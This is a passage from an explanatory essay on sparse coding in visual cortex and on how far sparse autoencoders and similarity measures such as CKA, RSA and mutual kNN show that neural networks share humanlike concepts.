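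Berkes and colleagues also found an increase under anaesthesia with a second measure, based on the share of units below a threshold. Unlike S, this measure doesn't increase when every response drops by a constant amount, so a uniform loss of background firing can't explain the increase by itself. A more serious weakness is that each electrode picked up several neurons together, which makes the measured sparseness too low. Berkes and colleagues argue that it does so equally in all conditions. The rat result is a reason for caution about recordings from anaesthetised animals, such as those in *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, which found sparse responses in the V1 of 14 mice.

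The ferret result is weaker evidence against sparse coding than it first seemed, because a sparse coding model can become less sparse as it learns. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, trained their spiking network twice with different starting values. When it started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, its units rarely fired at first, and sparseness decreased as the network approached its target firing rate. When it started with low thresholds and weak inhibition, sparseness increased. Both runs ended with similar sparseness and with receptive fields like those of monkeys. In Olshausen and Field's original program, sparseness could also increase or decrease, depending on the size of the initial dictionary elements.

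The theory is therefore compatible with the ferret data, but it would have been equally compatible with the opposite trend. Unless researchers can establish independently how a newborn cortex starts out, the developmental trend is little evidence for or against the theory. These simulations of learning do not apply to the rats, which were adults throughout. Some researchers still count the evidence against the theory. *Adaptation of spontaneous activity in the developing visual cortex* describes direct tests as finding no sign of an efficient sparse code emerging during development, or even finding the opposite.

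*High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Stringer et al., 2019) examined how many dimensions neural activity occupies. Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in mouse V1 while the mice saw 2,800 natural images, then applied PCA to the responses. The variance of the nth component fell roughly as 1/n. In a maximally sparse code, where each image has its own separate set of neurons, all components would carry about the same variance. With a 1/n decline over 2,800 components, the first ten carry about a third of the total variance. They argued that a much slower decline would make the code fragile, since tiny changes to an image could change the response completely. Their result is hard to reconcile with a maximally sparse code, but it doesn't rule out a moderately sparse one.

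### Predicting individual responses

In 2005 Olshausen and Field estimated that about 85 per cent of what V1 does remained unexplained. They thought physiologists had characterised around 40 per cent of its neurons, partly because electrodes tend to miss small or quiet cells. For those neurons, models explained perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in responses under natural conditions. Multiplying the two figures puts the explained share at 12 to 16 per cent. The estimate is rough, but Olshausen and Field had good reason to favour the standard picture of V1.

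Deep networks have since improved the predictions. Cadena and colleagues (2019) showed natural images to macaques and to VGG-19, a network trained to label photographs. The network's activations predicted the firing of V1 neurons better than a bank of Gabor filters did. The best predictions came from a layer several steps into the network, past the first layer, which has striped filters. V1 evidently does more than the stripe detection described in the standard picture.

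Sparse coding trained on natural scenes can also produce corners, curves and crosses, as well as stripes, when the dictionary is much larger than the input needs or the same elements can appear at any position in the image. Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2021) tested whether such elements help to predict V1 responses in *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*. They used recordings from 781 neurons in one awake macaque and 632 in another, made while the animals viewed black-and-white patterns such as bars, curves and crosses. For each neuron, they built a small network whose first layer contained 24 fixed filters, taken either from a sparse coding dictionary or from a set of Gabor filters, and trained only the later stage on the neuron's responses.

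In the first monkey, the average correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.453 with the sparse coding filters and 0.377 with the Gabor filters. Adding blob-like filters to the Gabor set raised its correlation only to 0.395. A network that learned nine filters from each neuron's responses reached 0.448. The sparse coding filters, learned from photographs alone, thus predicted responses about as well as filters fitted to the neurons. They helped most with neurons that responded more strongly to complex patterns than to any simple bar or edge, raising the correlation from 0.319 with Gabor filters to 0.408.

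This is probably the best evidence that the theory's features resemble those of V1, but it is weaker evidence that V1 uses a sparse code, because the small networks applied the filters to each image without searching for its sparsest description. They then fitted the remaining weights to the recordings. Filters from another source might have worked as well, and Cadena and colleagues had already predicted V1 responses better with features from a network trained to name objects than with Gabor filters.

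### Other objectives that produce the same filters

At least four other objectives yield Gabor-like filters when the training data are natural images.

| Objective | What training favours |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding | An accurate copy of the image from a few active units |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Units whose responses are statistically independent |
| Predictive coding | Higher units that predict the activity of lower ones, so that only the errors need passing on |
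| Slowness | Responses that change slowly while a video plays |
| Object classification | The correct label for a photograph |

Some of these models are closely related to sparse coding. ICA normally uses as many elements as pixels and leaves no reconstruction error. If it also assumes that most causes are absent from most images, it is the same as sparse coding with no noise and no spare elements. Ringach tested both and found that each produced too many stripes and too few blobs. Predictive coding overlaps with sparse coding too, because units in Olshausen and Field's program, like those in predictive coding, respond to the part of the image that other units have not yet reconstructed.

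Slowness is less closely related to sparse coding. When a cup drifts across a video, the brightness of a single pixel flickers, but an upright edge stays within the same small region for many frames. The response of a unit that detects upright edges anywhere in that region therefore changes slowly. Slowness tends to produce such units, which resemble the complex cells that the 1996 sparse coding model did not produce. Object classification has even less in common with sparse coding, but short edges still help distinguish a cup from a shoe because they make up the outlines of both.

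As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks V1's features are equally likely to reflect the statistics of natural images or to have some unrelated origin. They divide the 50 per cent for image statistics equally among the five objectives, so sparse coding starts at 10 per cent. The chance of striped filters is 90 per cent under each objective and 10 per cent under an unrelated origin. Finding striped filters in V1 then raises the probability that image statistics are responsible from 50 to 90 per cent. Sparse coding and each of its four rivals rise from 10 to 18 per cent, so sparse coding is no more likely relative to them than before.

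Striped filters are therefore good evidence that V1 is adapted to the statistics of natural images, but weak evidence that it uses the same algorithm as a sparse coding program, because several theories fit them equally well. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination. The surround effects are somewhat more informative because they suggest competition between neurons, although other models with inhibition can also produce it. The rat experiment was designed to test the theories where they disagree, and its result went against sparse coding.

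In his dispute with dxu, Cannell was too confident in citing sparse coding as the explanation of V1. But if very different objectives all produce stripe detectors, that lends some support to his broader claim that different learners converge because they learn from similar data. The support is strongest for edges, which are so common in natural images that almost any objective can make use of them. Learners with different objectives may still differ in how they represent less basic properties. For example, a program that has to reproduce a photograph of a cup must encode the pattern on the tablecloth, while a program that only has to name the cup can ignore it.

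## Where the same features appear in artificial networks

Features like those of V1 appear in artificial networks in two ways, which support different conclusions. Some networks learn striped filters while being trained for another purpose, such as labelling photographs. In other cases, a researcher applies a method derived from sparse coding to a trained network's activations. The researcher imposes the sparsity, so it is not evidence that the network itself uses a sparse code.

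### Filters in the first layer

AlexNet, a network trained to label photographs, won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. It is a convolutional network (CNN), so it slides each of its small filters across the whole image. Its training objective had no penalty on activity and no term for edges, but its first layer still learned blobs and oriented edges and bars of various sizes, as *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) describes. *Depth and Representation in Vision Models* (2022) reports Gabor filters in the first layer of ResNet50, a later and much deeper network. Part of the resemblance to V1 comes from the design, because a small filter can only respond to a small part of the image, a property that Olshausen and Field's program had to learn.

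Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured how closely first layers agree. They took the principal components of small patches from the training images, which are roughly gratings of different stripe widths, and calculated how strongly the filters respond to each one:

eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)².

Here uᵢ is a principal component, the w's are the K filters, and the list of e's is the network's energy profile. Profiles from networks of the same design with different random starting weights had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99. The correlation between profiles from two different designs, VGG11 and ResNet18, was 0.80 to 0.92. The correlation between a network's profiles before and after training was close to zero.

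Two experiments count against the obvious explanation that networks learn these filters because they are the best ones for recognising objects. When Chowers and Weiss fixed the first layer at its random starting values and trained only the rest, deep networks performed almost as well as usual. When they gave each photograph a random label, so that there were no real categories to learn, the first layer ended up with nearly the same profile (correlations of 0.90 to 0.96). The first result may not hold for every network. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski and colleagues found that performance fell quickly when the first one or two layers were random, and dropped to near chance with three or more.

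Chowers and Weiss then derived the profile for a very simple network without any nonlinear steps. If sᵢ is the strength of component i in the images, η the step size and t the number of training steps, then approximately

eᵢ ∝ [1 − (1 − ηsᵢ²)ᵗ] / sᵢ.

Early in training this is roughly proportional to sᵢ, so the filters give the most weight to the strongest components of the images. After very long training it approaches 1/sᵢ. The filters then amplify the weak components until all components contribute equally, and responses at different positions are no longer correlated. This is the removal of redundancy that Barlow proposed for sensory neurons, although the training objective has no term for it. The formula also fitted the profiles of ordinary networks well. In those networks, the correlation between responses ten pixels apart was above 0.5 with random filters and around 0.2 with learned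 ones.

The energy profile records which stripe widths the filters respond to but not their shapes, so two sets of filters with the same profile can look quite different. The formula also depends only on correlations between pairs of pixels, which don't capture the structure that produces edges. It therefore explains why the first layers of different networks respond to similar stripe widths, but not why so many of their filters look like pieces of edges.

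*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) compares filters directly and reports the same spatial filters across a wide range of filter sizes, layer depths and training datasets, even when the labels were random. But the networks trained on random labels used a different encoding overall. So networks can share filters but combine them differently, depending on what they have to learn.

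Networks can also become sparse without a sparsity penalty. In the doctoral thesis *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Bricken (2025) reports that networks trained to reconstruct small photographs from noisy copies became sparse and developed Gabor filters. Denoising is therefore another objective that can produce such filters from natural images.

### Units that recur in deeper layers

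In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of a network much like AlexNet from different random starting weights. All four reached almost the same accuracy. The researchers then matched each unit in one network to the unit in the same layer of another network whose activation correlated with it most strongly over a large set of photographs. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations close to 1 and the worst only about 0.3. All five convolutional layers had some units without a close counterpart. On average, units matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth.

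A unit in one network can lack a counterpart in another even when both networks represent the same feature. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for faces and another five, which would leave one unit unmatched even though both networks cover the same range of faces.

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid and colleagues extended the search to eight vision models with different designs. Some had learned from labels, some from captions and some from images alone, and three generated images. The researchers used a generator to produce 1,600 pictures and ran the other models on them. They kept a pair of units only if each was among the other's five closest matches. This typically left about 50 shared features. For pictures of a tench, a fish that people often hold up for the camera, these features included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, and things that are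 harder to name, such as shading and contours.

The researchers also tested what some of these units do in the generators. They reduced the activation of one or two units and searched for a generator input that would produce the altered pattern. In the resulting pictures, the beer was missing from a glass or the food from a plate. But in one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, two models' "tongue" units were active where a tongue would normally be. The units may have learned the usual surroundings of a tongue as much as the tongue itself.

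*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version of this method to larger vision models and to language models, counting two neurons as shared only if each was the other's best match. Untrained networks had very few such pairs. In trained networks, the number of shared neurons grew as a power of the total number, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with fifty times as many neurons has about ten times as many shared ones, so the proportion that are shared falls to about a fifth of its earlier value.

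The proposed explanation is that networks give each of the most important features its own neuron and represent the rest with shared neurons, in mixtures that vary from one network to the next. If the importance of the rth feature falls as 1/r^β, the number of features with their own neuron in a network of N neurons grows as N^(1/β). The measured exponents would correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

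Shared neurons also became more selective as models grew, and more of them specialised in computer code and mathematics. Dravid and colleagues used one that responds to JavaScript to pick out JavaScript from code in several programming languages. It scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. A neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored only 0.09. This is good evidence that some features recur even when they are much more specialised than the stripe detectors of V1.

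Recurrence does not always decrease steadily with depth. In Li and colleagues' networks, it recovered in the fifth layer. First layers reliably learn similar features because they work directly on pixels, whose statistics are much the same in all collections of photographs. In later layers, how much recurs depends partly on what researchers count as a match. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, 2026) compared 162 vision models by how they group objects and found that the dimensions that recur are easier to interpret than those specific to one model. Networks may also reach similar final representations by different steps, which *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) set out to examine.

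### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Most neurons in a large model are hard to interpret because many respond to several apparently unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. This can work because only a few features are present in any one input.

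*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) illustrates this with pictures of an elephant and a pink ball. When a vision network's activations for the two pictures were added together, the result was close to its activations for a single picture containing both. The same was true of photographs of a dog and a cat. Adding the pixels of two pictures instead gave a result no closer to the combined picture than the two pictures were to each other.

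A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate the overlapping features again. It receives an activation vector x from the network under study and rewrites it as a longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero:

- Encoder: z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)
- Decoder: x̂ = Dz + c
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E and D are tables of weights, b and c are constants, and training adjusts all four. The columns of D are the dictionary, and each column is a direction in activation space. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applied an SAE to a network trained on brain recordings. It used a variant called TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of z, sets the others to zero and drops the penalty.

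Apart from scaling, the loss is the one Olshausen and Field minimised, but the two methods differ in other ways.

| | Olshausen and Field | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Patches of photographs | Activations of a trained network |
| Objective | Small error and little activity | Small error and little activity |
| Coefficients | Positive or negative | Zero or positive |
| How the program finds them | Many small adjustments for each patch | One pass through the encoder |
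| What it learns | A dictionary | A dictionary and an encoder |
| What researchers compare the result with | Recorded neurons | Human judgement, or the effect of changing a feature |

The single pass makes SAEs fast enough for very large models, but it can give the wrong coefficients. *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications* (Bowren, 2021) showed that one pass is exactly right if no two dictionary elements overlap. Each non-negative coefficient is then the element's match with the input minus λ, or zero if that is negative. Superposition requires the elements to overlap, so this condition fails.

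Suppose two neurons have to represent three features, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Any two directions are 120 degrees apart, so they overlap by −0.5. An input contains the first feature with strength 1 and the second with strength 0.3, and λ is 0.05. The input's match with the three directions is 0.85, −0.2 and −0.65. The second match is negative because the first feature contributes −0.5 to it. Bowren's single pass gives the coefficients 0.8, 0 and 0, so it misses the second feature. Repeated adjustment like Olshausen and Field's, with negative coefficients ruled out, accounts for the overlap and settles on 0.9, 0.2 and 0. An SAE can learn a better encoder than the one in this example, but no single pass of this form is right for every mixture of two of the features.

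The problem is smaller when the overlaps are slight. Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues proved in *Sparse coding and autoencoders* (2017) that one ReLU layer can then usually identify which elements are active, if its weights are already close to the true dictionary.

### Why anyone expects the features to be real

Klindt and colleagues give a three-step argument that sparse coding can recover the features a network represents. It starts from identifiability theory, which studies when a learner is guaranteed to recover the hidden variables that generated its data. Reizinger and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a classifier trained to the lowest possible loss represents those variables up to a linear transformation, meaning that each neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the variables. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem assumes the network has as many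 dimensions as there are variables, whereas a network in superposition has fewer.

Suppose a layer's M dimensions are weighted sums of N variables, of which at most K are active at once. According to compressed sensing theory, the layer is very likely to preserve enough information to recover the variables if M is larger than a constant times K log(N/K). For 100,000 variables with 20 active at once, K log(N/K) is about 170, so a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions might be enough, depending on the constant. This guarantee applies to full sparse coding. O'Neill and colleagues proved that sparse autoencoders fall short of the best possible recovery, which Klindt and colleagues attribute to the autoencoders' simple encoder.

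Finally, since researchers don't know the true variables, they check the result by asking whether people can make sense of the features. In the word intrusion task, for example, people see the words that most activate a feature, plus one that doesn't, and try to pick the odd one out. Klindt and colleagues cite a study by Murphy and colleagues in which precision on such a task rose from 46 to 92 per cent when sparse features replaced those of an older method. But the right answer can depend on context. Among "apple", "orange" and "android", the intruder is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems.

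This last step, which matters for the dispute between Cannell and dxu, assumes that the true variables are easier for people to understand than mixtures of them. That may be true, but researchers who choose their methods by how well people understand the features cannot use those features as independent evidence that the network's concepts are human, because a feature that the network relies on but no person can name would count against the method.

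### New seeds and random networks

If SAEs recovered a fixed set of features, training one twice on the same network should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features recurred across seeds. They found the same effect in other layers, other models and another dataset. SAEs with a penalty on total activity were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, but that its dictionary should not be read as a complete list of the features the model uses.

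Bricken's thesis reports a more favourable result, in which features that SAEs found in two separately trained small language models matched much better than the models' neurons did. The two results are compatible, because features can recur more often than neurons and still recur less often than a fixed list of features would require. The thesis also reports that the features change with the size of the dictionary. A dictionary of 512 elements had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a dictionary of 4,096, that feature had split into three, one of them specific to data that decodes to ordinary text.

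Klindt and colleagues suspect that the imperfect encoder causes some of the instability, in which case a better method might recover the same features each time. More data may not be enough to achieve this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour "does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

In another test, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, that had random weights and had never been trained. They first called their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. They later changed the title to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which emphasizes the automated scoring of features. In this kind of scoring, a language model typically writes a label for each feature, and the score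 measures how well that label predicts when the feature is active.

A random network can contain features with sensible labels because random weights still turn the word "cup" into much the same pattern each time it occurs, so an SAE can find a direction for it. The structure comes from the text, just as the stripes in Olshausen and Field's dictionary came from photographs. A good score for a label therefore doesn't show that the network learned the feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the related question of whether SAEs do better than random baselines. Matching neurons between networks is a more demanding test of whether features were learned, because Dravid and colleagues found so few matches in untrained networks.

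### Regions instead of lines

SAEs also assume that each feature lies along a single line, which may be wrong. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a recent post from the interpretability company Goodfire, Fel, Kowal and Byun treat a concept as a region with several dimensions. Trees vary in size, species and leaf colour, so a network might represent them along several directions. A block-sparse featurizer groups dictionary elements into blocks and allows only a few blocks to be active at once. Within an active block, the coefficients can take any combination of values.

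The researchers tried this on DINOv3, a vision model, with blocks of up to 16 dimensions. Across 32,000 concepts, most blocks used only two to four. One block responded to arches, and positions within it corresponded to parts of an arch, from its foot to its top. This method also depends on the researchers' assumptions, since it looks for blocks from the start. But the blocks could have used anywhere from one to 16 dimensions. Fel and colleagues also report that the blocks described the activations more accurately and compactly than standard SAEs did.

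They also returned to InceptionV1, an older image classifier with a well-known family of curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. SAEs had found more detectors for angles that no single neuron covered. A single block represented the whole range of angles as one continuous space, and the separate neurons and SAE features were parts of that space.

This might explain part of the instability that Paulo and Belrose found. A continuous range of angles has no natural places to divide it, so one SAE could divide it at 0, 30 and 60 degrees and another at 15, 45 and 75. Few of their features would match, even though both had found the same region. If so, the low rate of recurrence understates how much the SAEs have in common. Nobody appears to have shown that this accounts for most of the mismatch in language models.

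### What the link to V1 supports

Cannell cited sparse coding as the start of a decade or more of work on shared representations, and he could have pointed to two real connections between V1 and artificial networks. The first is that natural images have the same low-level statistics for any learner, so early layers and simple cells end up with similar filters. The second is that researchers now use Olshausen and Field's objective, which they developed to explain V1, to decompose the activations of language models. The method's success there doesn't show that the models encode language the way V1 encodes images, just as using PCA on both mouse neurons and photographs doesn't show that the two are alike.

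Dxu asked about concepts, and a label on an SAE feature is weak evidence about those. Suppose researchers find a feature that is active on text about cups and call it "cup". The label summarises the examples they looked at. On other text, the feature might respond to mentions of kitchens or hot drinks, much as the tongue units were active where no tongue was visible. Researchers can rule out some of these alternatives by testing more examples.

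Researchers can also test a feature by changing it. When Bricken held one feature of a small language model at a high value, the model produced Arabic text, so the feature affects what the model writes. The same experiment with the cup feature might produce a paragraph about cups, but it would not test what the model infers about them.

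## Why similar encodings need not mean similar concepts

Amplifying one feature, as Bricken did with the Arabic feature, reveals little about how much two systems have in common overall. To measure that, researchers usually give both systems the same inputs and reduce the two sets of activations to a single score. Claims that networks resemble each other or brains rest largely on such scores.

### Three measures of similarity

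Suppose researchers show the same n pictures to two systems and record their activations in two tables, X and Y, each with one row per picture and one column per unit. The columns of X and Y do not correspond, so three common measures compare how the pictures relate to one another within each system. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) defines all three.

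Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts from the distance between every pair of rows. If D_X(i, j) is the distance between pictures i and j in system X, then

RSA = rank correlation between D_X(i, j) and D_Y(i, j), over all pairs of pictures.

Suppose the distances in a network are 1 between a cup and a bowl, 4 between the bowl and a shoe, and 4.5 between the cup and the shoe, while in a brain recording they are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. Rank-based RSA is 1 because the order is the same in both, and it ignores how much larger one distance is than another. Researchers may also choose a different distance or correlation for RSA, but *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that CKA does not allow this choice.

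Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

after subtracting each column's mean. The entries of XᵀY measure how strongly each unit in one system varies together with each unit in the other, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It ignores rotations of the activation space and changes of overall scale, but it does change if one direction is stretched more than another.

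Mutual k-nearest neighbours (mutual kNN) is

mutual kNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k,

where N_X(i) is the set of the k pictures closest to picture i in system X. If k is 10 and the two systems on average share four of a picture's ten neighbours, the score is 0.4. This measure ignores how far away the neighbours are, and it ignores the arrangement of everything outside the neighbourhoods. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, built a variant that gives each shared neighbour less weight the more the two systems disagree about its distance. At one setting, a neighbour that is twice as far away in one system as in the other counts for half.

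*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA and CKA depend only on the systems' representations, and the same is plainly true of mutual kNN. Two systems can therefore score a perfect 1 on any of these measures even if they use those representations differently to produce their outputs.

### What sharing a concept would require

Two systems share the concept of a cup to the extent that they do the following alike:

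- They group the same things together when the question is the same.
- They draw the same inferences about whatever they group as cups.
- They use the grouping to produce their output, whether that is a sentence or a movement of a robot's arm.
- They extend it to new cases in the same way, such as a cup made of biscuit.

A similarity score is evidence only about the first of these, and only for the sampled inputs. Even for those inputs, it measures only how close together the items are, and the boundary between cups and other things may depend on a later part of the system.

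A related problem in philosophy, which Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem, is what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs whenever an animal sees a dog, and sometimes also when it sees a horse in bad light. The pattern might mean "dog", in which case the animal sometimes mistakes a horse for a dog, or it might mean "dog, or horse in bad light", in which case there is no mistake. Both readings fit the correlation equally well. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply this problem to similarity scores. They say the scores can show that two systems organise information alike, but not what either system's states represent.

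Landau and Keren favour the view that content depends on function, including what the rest of the system does with a state. In Nicholas Shea's version, learning can establish such functions, so a language model could have genuine representations without an evolutionary history. Researchers would still have to study how the model uses its states.

### The same representation with different uses

Two systems that sort objects into cups and other things could both represent each object by two numbers. The first number is +1 if the object has a handle and −1 if it does not, and the second is +1 if it is hollow and −1 if it is solid. System A calls anything with a handle a cup, while system B calls anything hollow a cup.

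| Object | Representation in both systems | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | (+1, +1) | cup | cup |
| Hammer | (+1, −1) | cup | not a cup |
| Jam jar | (−1, +1) | not a cup | cup |
| Brick | (−1, −1) | not a cup | not a cup |

The two tables of activations are identical, so XᵀX, YᵀY and XᵀY are the same matrix and CKA is 1. RSA and mutual kNN are also 1. Yet the systems agree on only two of the four objects, the number expected by chance. Even with a thousand objects spread evenly over the four combinations, CKA would still be 1 and the systems would still disagree about half of them.

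Researchers can deliberately produce a related mismatch in real networks, which are more complicated. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes experiments that changed how the units inside a network were organised while its scores on RSA, CKA and a third measure stayed matched. The paper also says that nobody designed these measures to show that two systems work by the same mechanism, but people who cite a high score as evidence of shared concepts are using it for a similar purpose.

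### A distinction with almost no variance

In the first example both systems have all the relevant information, but the score can also be high when one system lacks some of it. Suppose eight cups differ in size, colour and whether they are cracked. System X represents size and colour as ±1 and the crack as ±0.1, so the cups are at the points (±1, ±1, ±0.1). System Y represents size and colour in the same way but has no coordinate for the crack.

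For these eight cups, XᵀX has 8, 8 and 0.08 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. YᵀY has 8 and 8, and so does XᵀY, apart from a row of zeros. CKA is therefore

128 / (√128.0064 · √128) ≈ 0.99998.

Anyone with access to X's activations can always tell which cups will hold coffee from the sign of the third coordinate. In Y, each cracked cup has exactly the same representation as a sound one, so any rule based on Y's activations gets four of the eight wrong.

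The difference barely affects CKA because CKA weights each feature by the square of its variance. The crack has a hundredth of the variance of size or colour, so it gets a ten-thousandth of the weight. The other measures do not reliably detect the problem either.

| Measure | Score for X and Y |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99998 |
| RSA, correlating the distances | 0.999 |
| RSA, correlating their ranks | 0.91 |
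| Mutual kNN, k = 1 | 1 |

RSA with ranks is lowest because ranking counts a tiny difference in distance as much as a large one. Mutual kNN is 1 because each cup's nearest neighbour in both systems is the cup that differs from it only in the crack.

Trained networks contain important features with little variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to output two features of a list. The easy feature was the value of a single entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks computed both perfectly on lists not used in training. Once computed, the two features had the same role, since each determined one of the network's outputs.

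*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later review of these experiments, reports that the easy feature accounted for more than half of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one for about 5 per cent. A plot of the first two principal components showed two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. Someone who looked only at this plot would conclude that the network had learned a much simpler task than it had.

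Lampinen and colleagues found two main reasons for the imbalance. One is that networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned first end up with more variance. Training a network on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not remove it. The other reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To tell whether exactly one of two entries is 1, it can check that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for each of the two combinations that qualify. These methods leave different patterns of activity. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every combination of values of the entries it depended on, the imbalance disappeared. Similar biases appeared in image networks and in transformers, although some combinations of design, task and training method weakened or reversed them.

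The imbalance affects comparisons between networks. Under RSA, networks that had learned both features looked much like networks that had learned only the easy one, and very unlike those that had learned only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on several easy features. Yet the hard-feature networks all solved the same hard tasks, and the easy-feature networks could not. RSA similarity was therefore a misleading guide to which of these networks computed the same thing.

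Giving every direction equal weight, however little it varies, would be a poor remedy. Older measures did this, and *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* notes that it made trained and untrained networks look alike. In response, Kornblith and colleagues proposed linear CKA in 2019. A direction with little variance may be noise, or it may represent a meaningful detail, such as the crack in a cup, and the activations alone are not enough to tell which.

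### High scores between unrelated systems

Even systems with nothing in common can score well above zero on measures of representational similarity. Gröger and colleagues trace this to the width of the representations and the number of layers that researchers search.

Suppose X and Y contain independent random numbers with variance 1, for n pictures and d units per system. Each entry of XᵀY/n averages n random products, which mostly cancel, so its expected square is about 1/n. Summing over the d² entries gives a CKA numerator of about d²/n. The denominator is about d if n is much larger than d, so the score is about d/n. When d is not small compared with n, d/(n + d) is a better approximation. With 1,024 pictures, two unrelated systems of 128 units would score about 0.11, two of 1,024 units about 0.5, and two of 8,192 units about 0.89.

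Activations in real networks are less evenly spread than random numbers, so these figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. But wider networks still tend to get higher scores on the same sample, even when the networks have real similarities. Brain recordings are particularly vulnerable to this problem because they often cover many neurons or measurement points but few stimuli.

Mutual kNN has a much lower baseline. If the two systems are unrelated, each of a picture's k neighbours in X has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k neighbours in Y. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1) regardless of width, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures.

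Having more layers inflates both measures. Researchers rarely know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare all pairs and report the highest score. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be well above their average. In a simulation with random numbers, the highest CKA score was systematically higher for two models with 128 layers each than for two with 2 layers each. Larger networks tend to be wider and deeper, so raw scores can rise with size even if the networks become no more alike.

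Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling:

1. Calculate the score for the correctly matched tables.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that the row for a cup in X now sits opposite, say, the row for a shoe in Y. Calculate the score again.
3. Repeat this many times (they used 200 shuffles in their tests) and add the original score to the list.
4. Find the threshold τ that marks the top 5 per cent of the list.
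5. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below the threshold.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two narrow networks score 0.30 with a threshold of 0.125, and two wide ones score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. Both pairs have a corrected score of 0.2, so the raw score doubled only because the threshold rose.

If researchers report the best pair of layers, they have to apply each shuffle to all layers of Y at once and record the best score. They then compare the original best score with these shuffled best scores. Correcting each pair separately and then choosing the best still inflates the result. When Gröger and colleagues applied the full correction to real models, CKA scores largely stopped rising with model capability, while mutual kNN scores still rose.

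The correction assumes that any row could equally well have come in any position. This fails if, for example, the sample contains many frames from the same video, and researchers must then restrict the shuffling. The null hypothesis, that the two systems have no relationship at all, is also very weak. Researchers could reject it merely because both systems turn similar inputs into similar activations, which even an untrained network does to some extent.

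Untrained networks can look more alike than trained ones. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for trained models, and were also more alike on a neighbour-based measure. These scores are uncorrected and come from a fairly small sample of inputs, so chance probably contributes to both. Comparison with untrained networks is still a useful second check, because shuffling cannot separate what a network learned from what its design and the inputs would have produced without training.

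### Different representations behind the same output

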